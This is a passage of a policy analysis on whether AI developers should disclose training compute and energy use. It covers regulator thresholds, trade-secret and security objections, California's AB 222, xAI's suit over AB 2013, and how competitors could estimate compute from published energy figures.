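Sastry and colleagues also explain why governments should not wait for a model's release. A model is easiest to notice during training. Once it exists, running a copy takes relatively little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy in use. Thieves could steal the parameters, and a dangerous model could do damage while only its developer was using it.

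Heim and Koessler (2024), whose paper is also called *Training Compute Thresholds* but is separate from the Joint Research Centre study, link compute to risk in several steps. More compute reduces a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, and lower loss usually comes with greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and its mistakes matter more because people rely on it more. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect and call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

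They still think compute is the best first check, largely because it is known early. A developer planning a run that costs tens of millions of dollars has to work out the compute in advance for its own budget, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Compute is also hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold gets a weaker model, but it might be able to lower its score on a particular test without losing much real capability.

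A regulator could also check a developer's reports against cloud billing records. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computing each customer used without needing to see the model's design or training data.

Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an "initial filter". A developer that crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the government and test its model, and the results would determine which restrictions apply. Other laws already work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although having many users doesn't prove that a platform is harmful.

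*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify the government before any training run above $10^{26}$ FLOP, and that only those that accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models. The paper argues that the burden would be light because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends reporting requirements even for a project run by the government itself, with very cautious thresholds at first.

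Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. They gave it because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added about 1% to the total. Two years later, Reflection AI used roughly twice as many GPU-days on reinforcement learning for Beam as on pretraining. A warning system that counted only pretraining would now miss much of the compute that makes a model capable.

The safety argument for disclosure assumes that danger rises with compute, that developers can predict their compute and can't easily hide it, and that a government has the staff and legal power to act on a warning. The first assumption is the most disputed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no compute threshold.

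### Why the figure goes to a regulator

An early warning is useful mainly to those who can act on it. A government can demand test results, inspect a developer's security or, if the law allows, delay a training run. The public can do none of these things, so publishing the figure would make the warning little more useful, and it would reveal a model to competitors and foreign governments months before its release.

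Supporters of reporting recognise that the information is sensitive. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, warn that a regulator's collection of compute reports would be a "uniquely attractive target for commercial and sovereign espionage". Employees who left the regulator for a developer's rival could also take valuable knowledge with them. These risks are reasons to collect as little information as possible and guard it well, and they are even stronger reasons against publishing it.

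Publication could still help safety. Outside researchers use public information to estimate which companies have the most compute, and journalists could notice if a regulator ignored a very large training run. But a regulator could allow this scrutiny by publishing the names of models above the threshold without their compute figures, much as the EU plans to do.

Governments may also want to reassure each other. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the United States overestimated the Soviet missile force and came under political pressure to expand its own. They suggest that countries could reduce similar fears about AI by showing how they use their compute, although this could sometimes make a race worse. But each government would need to inform only the other governments concerned.

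### What each aim needs

| | Environmental accountability | Safety oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Anyone, including buyers and researchers | A regulator that can act |
| Timing | At release, then regularly while the model is in use | Before training starts |
| Main figure | Energy, plus the source of the electricity | Compute |
| Precision | Enough to rank similar models | Usually the order of magnitude |
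| What to count | All development, and inference | Whatever makes the model more capable |
| Models covered | Many, including mid-sized ones | The few largest |

Neither energy nor compute is a good substitute for the other. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. Under the same assumptions as before, the same amount of arithmetic on H100 chips would take about 300 megawatt-hours. A regulator that tracked only energy would think the H100 run was about a quarter of the size, although it could produce a model at least as capable.

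Judging a model's climate impact requires more than its training compute or energy use. BLOOM, an openly released model of almost exactly the same size as GPT-3, used about a third as much energy in training. But Bahi and colleagues cite estimates that put BLOOM's emissions at 24.7 tonnes, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's 552. Most of the difference that energy use doesn't explain comes from the electricity supply.

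Safety oversight also requires less precise figures than environmental accountability does. Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method of measuring compute is critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the average gap of 1.4 times between the two ways of estimating compute equals about three months of growth. It would matter to a regulator only for models close to the threshold. But an error of that size could easily lead a buyer comparing two similar models to rank the wrong one first.

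It is just as hard to time disclosure to suit both purposes. The energy figure in the EU's documentation form could reach buyers in time to be useful, if they were allowed to see it, but the compute figure comes too late to warn anyone. A notice given before training could serve as a warning, but it can contain only a forecast of energy use, and it leaves out the restarts, failures and later inference that an environmental account should include.

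Even an accurate total might not serve both environmental accountability and safety oversight. Failed experiments use electricity, so they belong in an environmental account, but if they add nothing to the finished model, a safety regulator can learn little from them about what it can do.

The two sides propose thresholds a thousandfold apart. By Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimates, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs about \$70 million in computing, which implies about \$70,000 for a run of $10^{23}$. A company spending \$70 million can afford a compliance team, but a university group spending \$70,000 probably can't, and its report would be of very little use to a safety regulator.

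Developers could still use many of the same records for both reports. A log of which chips ran, where and for how long would provide most of the data either one needs, and Sastry and colleagues note that compute reports could also help governments assess environmental impact. The two purposes conflict more over who may see the results. Environmental accountability depends on publishing energy figures, but these can reveal roughly how much compute a model took, which safety oversight would disclose only to the regulator.

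## The case for withholding: security and competition

In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training compute, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did not explain what a rival could do with the compute figure alone. The report also describes a danger that may be relevant, "acceleration risk", in which developers that feel they are in a race could lower their safety standards and build powerful systems sooner.

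Elon Musk's xAI made a more detailed case for secrecy when it sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data. In its complaint, xAI called training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a motion the following month, it argued that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it trains its models (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the motion at more length). But a list of data sources reveals much more about how a company works than an energy total does. Trade groups have addressed compute and energy more directly.

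### Four different harms

Opponents of disclosure tend to mention several harms together, although each one depends on different information.

The first harm is that a rival may learn about a developer's strategy and efficiency. Anyone can test how good a released model is. A rival that also knew the model's training compute could judge how much of that quality came from more compute and how much from better methods. If a strong model took surprisingly little compute, the rival would learn that a more efficient method existed and was worth looking for, though not what it was. A published energy total could cause the same harm because it gives some indication of compute.

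Developers have few ways other than secrecy to protect such knowledge. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that copyright requires a human author, which a model's parameters lack, and that patents don't cover abstract ideas such as a description of a new algorithm. Much of AI progress comes from data curation, large computing budgets, management and know-how. The law protects these only as trade secrets, and that protection ends once they become public.

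A rival state might also use the figures to estimate a country's computing capacity, and speed up its own programme if it seemed to be behind. A figure for one finished model is poor evidence of national capacity, since it covers one past use of some of one company's chips. The reports on large clusters that the US government briefly required would have been far more useful to a foreign government. Secrecy can also cause a race, as the Cold War's "missile gap" suggests. An accurate figure could alarm a rival or reassure it, depending on what the rival had assumed.

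Spies and saboteurs need information such as where the chips are, what equipment a site uses and how it gets its power and water. The total energy used to train a finished model includes none of this. Frequent readings of energy use at a particular site would be more sensitive, because a sudden rise might show that a large training run had begun.

Finally, someone might steal the figures from the government that collected them. This objection applies only to confidential reporting to regulators, since published figures are already available to anyone.

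### What trade groups told the Commerce Department

Theft was a prominent concern when trade groups commented in October 2024 on the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule. The department had proposed that companies email their answers. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected that the usual practice of encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email fails if an attacker gets into the inbox. It wanted the department to keep the reports in an isolated system with strict access controls and to consider a secure portal like one the government's cybersecurity agency already ran. SIIA cited recent breaches of government-held data but didn't describe any.

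CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, asked the department to spell out its security measures in the rule and to collect as little data as possible. The proposal already treated the reports as confidential under the Defense Production Act, but the Act lets the government release such information if withholding it would harm national defence. CCIA wanted the rule to state that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for the same exemption and called the information "highly sensitive".

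The three groups mainly objected to how often companies would have to report and how much time it would take, and none rejected reporting outright. The department had estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each, and all three groups thought this too low. SIIA and CCIA suggested reporting once or twice a year instead of quarterly, and the Chamber suggested once a year.

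SIIA and CCIA also asked for a consistent way of measuring compute, based on principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They apparently thought companies could report compute to the government if everyone calculated it the same way.

Their security concerns were reasonable, because the proposed database would have held plans for future training runs, the locations of large clusters, and details of how companies protected their models' parameters. A thief would gain much more from these than from the compute totals of models already on sale. The comments therefore support collecting less information and guarding it better, but they don't show that telling a regulator how much compute a finished model took would be dangerous.

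### California's AB 222

The argument over publishing energy figures came to a head in California in 2025. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 222 in January, mainly out of concern that data centres would raise other customers' electricity bills. The bill changed a great deal over the next six months:

| Version | What developers would publish | What data centres would report |
|---|---|---|
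| January 2025 | Estimated energy used to develop a model | Energy use, to the developer and the state energy commission |
| April 2025 | Energy used to develop each model above $10^{25}$ operations, and the share generated in California | Name, address and contact details, to the energy commission |
| May 2025 | The same, plus the energy used each year to run the model | The same |
| July 2025 | Nothing | Power usage effectiveness (PUE), to the utilities regulator |

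The first version of AB 222 would have required a developer to tell its data centres that it was training a model, ask them for their energy figures, and publish an estimate based on those figures. The Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 222 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) recommended removing these "complicated and circular" steps but keeping the developer's duty to publish.

The April version required a developer to publish the energy figure on its website, free and in understandable form, before selling the model or letting others use it. The bill covered the energy used to "develop" a model, which could include experiments and failed runs, but the legislature's analyses usually described it as the energy used in training. A developer's figure could have changed considerably depending on which interpretation it used.

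Business groups opposed the bill on grounds of trade secrecy and security. The fullest reply is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 222 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 May. Bauer-Kahan herself chaired the committee, so it was hardly neutral.

On trade secrecy, the Los Angeles County Business Federation argued that energy and water disclosures would expose "highly sensitive operational data", especially at data centres that serve hundreds of customers. The committee answered that a company claiming a trade secret must show that disclosure would harm it financially, and offered three reasons to doubt this:

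- Energy use doesn't necessarily indicate a model's quality. DeepSeek had produced a model comparable to its rivals' with much less energy, and had gained by saying so.
- Google had disclosed the energy it used to train language models in 2022 and 2023 without any apparent loss.
- Companies such as Meta already published their data centres' total electricity use, from which competitors could probably estimate the energy used for AI.

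The fact that equally good models can take very different amounts of energy to train is also partly an argument for withholding, because an energy figure then reveals how efficient a developer is. DeepSeek had an impressive result to advertise, but a company with a poor result would be worse off publishing it, and a company with an excellent one might still want to keep rivals from looking for its method. DeepSeek also published chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3, not energy.

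Google's experience is better evidence, though rivals wouldn't normally announce what they had learned from its figures. The third reason is weak because a company-wide total doesn't show how much electricity went into training.

The Data Center Coalition and other groups warned of "cyber threats, industrial espionage, and potential exploitation by foreign adversaries". They said national security concerns had kept Virginia, the country's largest data-centre market, from advancing a similar bill. Committee staff found that the Virginia bill's author had withdrawn it at a hearing, and they found no sign in the legislature's online archives that security was the reason.

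The committee also noted that California already collected energy figures from buildings larger than 50,000 square feet, including data centres, and showed them on a public map. The committee knew of no major security problem that had resulted.

The committee had the stronger argument, because the groups mostly described information other than what the bill required. TechNet, a technology trade group, and its allies objected to disclosing "computer workloads, energy consumption and changes, water consumption and changes, water sourcing". Someone planning an attack might want to know where a site gets its water or when its workload changes. The bill would have required one energy total per model, published after training, and later an annual total for running it. The only geographical detail in the published figures was the percentage of the energy generated in California, which wouldn't have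 identified a site.

Both Assembly analyses also repeated the unsupported claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. They put the energy used to train GPT-4 at about 50 gigawatt-hours, a figure OpenAI had not published. The privacy committee took it from an article by Global X, an investment firm. Legislators were therefore using the kind of figures that disclosure might have replaced when they considered whether to require it.

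The privacy committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 1, and the full Assembly passed it by 57 to 18 on 2 June. The Senate then removed the developers' duty to publish. The version described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 222 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would only have required data centres to report their PUE to the utilities regulator twice a year. The regulator could publish aggregate energy use but not an individual customer's.

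The business groups welcomed the change and agreed that PUE "raises fewer concerns surrounding trade secrets, security, and privacy". They also pointed out that it measures only how efficiently a building runs its cooling and other support systems. Two data centres with the same PUE could use very different amounts of electricity, and neither ratio would show how much went into any model.

Even this version failed in the Senate Appropriations Committee, which put the bill on its suspense file and held it there on 29 August. Appropriations committees often use the suspense file to stop bills quietly (CalMatters, 2025). LegiScan's *CA AB222* (2025) recorded no further action by June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *California Eyes 2026 for AI Data Center Bills After Setbacks* (2025) attributed the failure of that year's data-centre bills to opposition from Silicon Valley.

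Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a separate bill that would have made data centres report their water use. According to Mayer Brown's *Efforts to Regulate California Data Centers Falter* (2025), he was reluctant to impose "rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without understanding their effects on businesses and consumers.

By the time AB 222 failed, it no longer required any model-level figures, so its failure is little evidence of whether legislators thought disclosing them was dangerous.

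### Trade secrets and the Constitution

A US state that tried again might face a lawsuit over trade secrets. Under California law, information is a trade secret if it has actual or potential economic value because others don't generally know it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A number can qualify, but Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim trade secret protection for specific instructions, such as a recipe, than for general information, which reveals less.

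A company can challenge forced disclosure under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Pesticide makers had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data under a law that, for some years, promised to keep it secret. The Court held that the agency could not use data from those years to approve competitors' products without paying for it.

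Courts normally treat a regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value as a taking, without further inquiry. Otherwise, they apply the *Penn Central* test, weighing how much value the owner loses, whether the owner reasonably expected to keep the property when investing in it, and the nature of the government's action.

According to Musser, only one court has struck down an entire law for taking trade secrets. The law, a Massachusetts statute, required tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. The two judges in the majority disagreed about why it was invalid. One thought that publishing a secret destroys it completely and is therefore automatically a taking, while the other applied the *Penn Central* balancing test.

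A company can also argue that a disclosure law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. Courts give states more room to regulate commercial speech than other speech. Under the *Zauderer* test, a state may require purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures unless they are unjustified or unduly burdensome. The stricter *Central Hudson* test requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary.

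### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI used both arguments against AB 2013, the California law on training data. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including their sources, size and dates. OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries, but xAI asked a federal court to block enforcement while its case proceeded.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request in March 2026. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had described its secrets in such general terms that he could not find that it was likely to win. Before the ruling, Hattingh had similarly argued that xAI could disclose that it filters data without revealing its filtering method, which might be valuable.

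The speech claim came closer to succeeding. In the extracts quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He was inclined to think they met the *Zauderer* conditions, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win under *Central Hudson*, but not a likelihood. Evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use to consumers, or that the law demanded more than it needed to.

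xAI appealed. In November 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision, and the court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* worry that a broad ruling for xAI could also undo other transparency laws.

### How a single energy figure might fare

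No court in these cases has ruled on a model's training energy, so what follows is an extrapolation. A developer challenging a law like the early AB 222 could avoid xAI's main mistake because, with only one number in dispute, it could explain exactly what a rival would calculate from it and how the rival would benefit. The strength of its case would depend on how much a competitor can calculate and whether the developer had already published its compute or chip-hours for the same model.

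Hattingh's distinction between general and specific information favours the state here. An energy total is precise, but it reveals the outcome of training without describing the process. Hattingh argues that disclosing mere clues to a secret isn't enough for an automatic taking. However, a court might treat the number itself as the secret. On the first Massachusetts judge's reasoning, publishing it would then destroy the whole property, however little that property was worth.

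Timing would matter too. A developer that trained a model before anyone proposed such a law could say it had expected to keep the figure private, but that claim would be much weaker if training began after the law passed. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since 2022, which makes it more vulnerable to this claim than a rule that covers only future models.

In a compelled-speech challenge, the state would benefit from energy use being a fact rather than an opinion, even if developers have to estimate it. But Bernal upheld AB 2013 for now partly because knowing a model's training data can help consumers judge its quality. Knowing how much energy training used is little help with that, so the state would have to rely on its interest in protecting the environment. Safety would be a poor justification for publication, since a company could reply that a confidential report to a regulator would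 serve the same purpose. The Ninth Circuit's split decision on California's climate law, SB 253, at least shows that the court will let a state require some emissions reports.

Musser suggests that legislators can reduce the risk by giving companies a procedure for claiming compensation, as the pesticide law did, and by not promising secrecy. The second suggestion conflicts with what SIIA, CCIA and the Chamber asked of the Commerce Department. If a US regulator promises to keep compute and energy figures confidential, companies will be more willing to hand them over, but under *Monsanto* the government might have to pay those companies if it later published the figures.

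## What an outsider can work out from a compute or energy figure

How much a published figure could hurt a developer depends on what a competitor can calculate from it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published nearly all the inputs needed to check such a calculation. If Meta had published only the energy used in training, a competitor could have worked out the training compute to within about a factor of four either way. That would have revealed fairly little about Meta's total computing capacity but more about how efficient its methods were, which is probably what a competitor would most like to know.

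### Checking Meta's figures

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model 405 billion parameters, all of them active on every token, and 15.6 trillion training tokens. Counting operations gives

$$C = 6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which matches the total in the paper.

Meta's model card, a fact sheet released with the model, adds 30.84 million H100-hours at 700 watts per chip. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision, the format Meta used, as $9.89 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. The implied utilisation is therefore

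$$U = \frac{3.8 \times 10^{25}}{30.84 \times 10^{6} \times 3600 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14}} \approx 34.5\%$$

Meta reports 38–43% utilisation while the chips were running, and says more than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. It gives 41% for the setup used for most of the run, on 16,384 chips, and multiplying that by 90% gives 37%. The small remaining gap may come from fine-tuning, which the chip-hours could include but the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ figure does not.

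At 700 watts each, the chips used 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Adding Epoch AI's allowances for the rest of the server and the building would raise that to about 42.

An emissions figure can reveal almost as much as an energy figure. Meta's 8,930 tonnes for the largest Llama 3.1 model works out at 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour of chip energy, and the two smaller models have nearly the same ratio. Someone who knew the local grid's emissions per megawatt-hour could work back from the total to the chip-hours. But Meta's market-based figure, which counts its renewable energy purchases, is zero for all three models, so an outsider can't use it to estimate chip-hours.

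### Working backwards from energy alone

Suppose a rival had seen only the 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Rearranging the earlier relations gives

$$C = \frac{E}{W \times S \times \mathrm{PUE}} \times 3600 \times H \times U$$

where $E$ is in kilowatt-hours and $W$, the power per chip, is in kilowatts. The fraction is the number of chip-hours. The rival has to guess everything on the right except $E$.

A sensible first guess would be H100 chips, 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation (the middle of Epoch AI's typical range) and a total that covers only the chips. That gives $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 16% too high. Changing one assumption at a time has these effects:

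| Changed assumption | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Older A100 chips | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 8-bit arithmetic | $8.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 30% utilisation | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 50% utilisation | $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Total includes servers and an efficient building (PUE 1.08) | $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Total includes servers and an average building (PUE 1.58) | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ |

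If every guess were off in the same direction, which is unlikely, the estimate could be as low as $6 \times 10^{24}$ or as high as $1.1 \times 10^{26}$, a 17-fold range. The low end is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the high end is above California's threshold for frontier models. For a model trained today, the rival would also have to consider newer chips that do more arithmetic per watt, which would raise the top of the range.

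What the total covers can change an outsider's estimate more than whether the chips were A100s or H100s. Meta's documents show how easily a rival could misjudge this. *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*, a question on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, quotes a passage on Llama 2 saying that Meta used the chips' rated power and left out the rest of the servers, the network and cooling. The Llama 3.1 card describes its power figure as "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but it lists 700 watts, which is the H100's rated power with no visible adjustment.

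AI21 Labs's 2024 figures, 570–760 megawatt-hours and $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, provide another check. Assuming H100s at 40% utilisation and an energy total that includes servers and the overhead of an efficient building, the estimate is 5.9 to $7.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, very close to AI21's figure. Assuming A100s and a total that covers only the chips, it is 6.4 to $8.5 \times 10^{23}$, nearly as close. A rival could therefore get the compute about right while being wrong about both the hardware and what the energy total covers.

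The method does worse on Meta's smaller models, which Meta also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calculates $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Given the 1.46 million H100-hours on the model card, that implies a utilisation of only 14%. The same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model gives 25%. The model card gives no reason for these low figures, though the chip-hours may include work that the formula leaves out. Whatever the reason, a rival who assumed 40% utilisation would have overestimated the compute by a factor of 2.9 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one.

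Utilisation also varied between generations. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) derived a utilisation of 49% for Meta's first-generation LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters. It did so from a single sentence published by Meta, which said that each chip processed about 380 tokens per second. Utilisation for Meta's models therefore ranges from 14% to 49%, and outsiders have few other cases to learn from. Epoch AI had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute.

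### What each further detail adds

The order in which a rival learned the remaining details would affect the steps, but one plausible sequence for Llama 3.1 405B looks like this:

| What the rival knows | Range for compute (FLOP) | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Energy total | $6 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 17 |
| Also that the chips were H100s | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 10 |
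| Also that the total covers only the chips | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ | 3.3 |
| Also that the arithmetic was 16-bit | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ to $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.7 |
| Also the parameters and training tokens | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 1 |

The last 1.7-fold range assumes a utilisation between 30% and 50%, so Meta's smaller models would have fallen outside it.

The parameter count lets the rival estimate the amount of training data, though it doesn't narrow the compute range on its own. Dividing 3.3 to $5.5 \times 10^{25}$ by six times 405 billion gives 14 to 23 trillion tokens, a range that includes the 15.6 trillion Meta used.

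A rival might not need the parameter count. Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to find the best model size for a given amount of compute. For $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, Meta's scaling law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, almost exactly what Meta used. A rival with a similar law could have guessed both numbers from the compute figure.

Using a scaling law to estimate a model's size and training data from its compute fails for models that are small on purpose. Meta trained its smaller models on far more text than the scaling law would suggest, because small models are cheaper to run. Scaling Meta's recommendation down to $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP gives roughly 60 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, but the model Meta trained with that compute had 8 billion parameters and used about 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is imprecise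 even for a large model, since Meta found that at high compute, small shifts in the balance between size and data barely changed the results.

Training time doesn't narrow the compute range either, but it reveals the size of the cluster. A rival who knew the chip and what the energy total covered could divide 21.6 gigawatt-hours by 0.7 kilowatts to get 30.84 million chip-hours, without guessing utilisation or precision. If Meta had also said the run took 78 days, the rival could have worked out that it used about 16,400 chips. Meta published the number of chips, up to 16,384, but not the total training time, so a reader can instead calculate that the run took at least 78 days. A metered energy total would give a less exact result, because chips don't always draw their rated power.

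So energy figures can reveal something about a developer's capacity, but mostly a minimum. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 chips, of which this run used at most 16,384, and the figure doesn't cover the company's other clusters. The gap between the figure and total capacity is probably larger for OpenAI. A training figure for one of its models would not have shown how many GPUs it had or how much of its compute went to inference. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and one estimate cited there put inference at 44% of its compute.

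OpenAI has since given a cluster size without the other details. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it had used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas for pretraining (Lü (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate of the model's compute as about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. A run of that size would take about nine months on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. OpenAI probably used faster chips or lower precision, or the estimate is too high, but a rival can't tell which from the cluster size.

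### What outsiders do without a figure

Epoch AI's database shows that outsiders can estimate a model's training compute even when its developer publishes nothing. If Epoch AI can't count operations or use hardware records, it infers compute from benchmark scores (results on standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and reads off how much compute a model with a given score would typically need. It also checks the estimate against other benchmarks and what it knows about the developer's hardware.

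Each entry in the database has a confidence label with a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within 10 and "speculative" within 31. GPT-4's entry is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports. A rival could estimate training compute to within about a factor of 4 either way from an energy total alone, so publishing that total could turn a speculative estimate into a nearly confident one. Many of the newest leading models have no estimate, according to Our World in Data, and neither do about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database.

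Estimates based on test results also assume that the developer is about as efficient as its peers, a weakness that matters a great deal to the argument about secrecy. If a developer had found a way to get the same score with a fifth of the compute, the method would overestimate its compute fivefold, and nobody outside would notice without an independent compute figure. Because of this assumption, Epoch AI warns researchers not to use these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores.

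### Measuring a developer's efficiency

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how a rival might do this. They studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted an equation of this form:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = a + 0.79 \log_{10} C + \text{period} + \text{developer} + \text{model}$$

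Here $y$ is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted for guessing, and $C$ is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term covers progress shared by the whole field, the developer term covers a company's lasting advantage, and the model term covers the rest.

The equation lets a rival convert a better score into an amount of compute. Suppose two companies release models in the same period with equal compute, and one scores 60% while the other scores 50%. The gap in log-odds is 0.41. Dividing by 0.79 gives 0.51, and $10^{0.51}$ is about 3.3. The lower-scoring company would need about 3.3 times as much compute to match the other's score.

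The study estimates that DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and the best companies about 61 times. Some of this advantage may come from compute that the study didn't count rather than secret techniques. Microsoft is near the top, at 60.5. It trained its phi-4 model on text written by OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, and a 2025 Epoch AI article written with Google DeepMind staff estimates that generating that text alone took compute equal to about a quarter of that used in pretraining. Nvidia, also near the top, made its Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the result to imitate the original, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A rival who saw only the small model's compute might mistake the contribution of a larger model for a breakthrough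 in efficiency.

The differences within companies are nearly as large. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after adjusting for release date. One surprisingly good model is therefore weak evidence that its developer has a lasting advantage.

The study reveals very little about the companies that rivals most want to know about. It estimates OpenAI's developer term at 0.81 with a standard error of 0.69. Converted into compute, the 95% interval runs from about a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to more than 500 times it. Anthropic's interval is similarly wide. One reason is that neither company publishes its compute, so Mertens and colleagues had to rely on an outsider's guesses for the two companies' models. Publishing compute for each model would replace those guesses with the figures that competitors lack,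 which supports the developers' case for secrecy better than most of the arguments they made in California.

### How well compute predicts capability

When one company trains its models in one way, compute can predict test results very well. Meta trained small models with up to $10^{22}$ FLOP and measured how likely they were to produce correct answers. It then used those models and the older Llama 2 family to convert that likelihood into test accuracy. When it extrapolated to a run with almost 4,000 times as much compute, it slightly underestimated the 405B model's score on ARC Challenge, a science test.

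Across companies, the prediction is much weaker. Denain (2025) found in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that accuracy rises with estimated compute, but the trends leave out many of the best models because Epoch AI has no compute estimates for them. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, compute accounts for about a third of the variation in scores among all 809 models.

Their more striking result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They calculated that share by applying the equation to the best model at each end of the period, Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It is weak evidence on its own, because it assumes that GPT-4.5's compute was about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's highest estimate for any model is less than a quarter of that, even though its estimates include GPT-6 Astra, which came out a year and a half later. Mertens and colleagues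 acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain, and the broad result holds without them. But they also exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the study provides little evidence about most of the leading models of 2026.

A rival comparing models from different years also has to allow for efficiency gains shared across the field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fivefold a year (95% interval 2 to 10) with the LLaMA family as the reference point, or fourfold (1 to 10) with Llama 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that some of the most important improvements save more compute as models get larger. A small competitor that learned of a frontier developer's method might therefore get a much smaller efficiency gain from it.

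### Anthropic's ceiling of $10^{26}$

Outsiders can draw conclusions about other developers from even a vague compute figure. On 5 December 2026, the LessWrong user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic had said its frontier models mostly used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and in many cases considerably less. The user inferred that unmonitored developers with much smaller clusters might soon build dangerous models.

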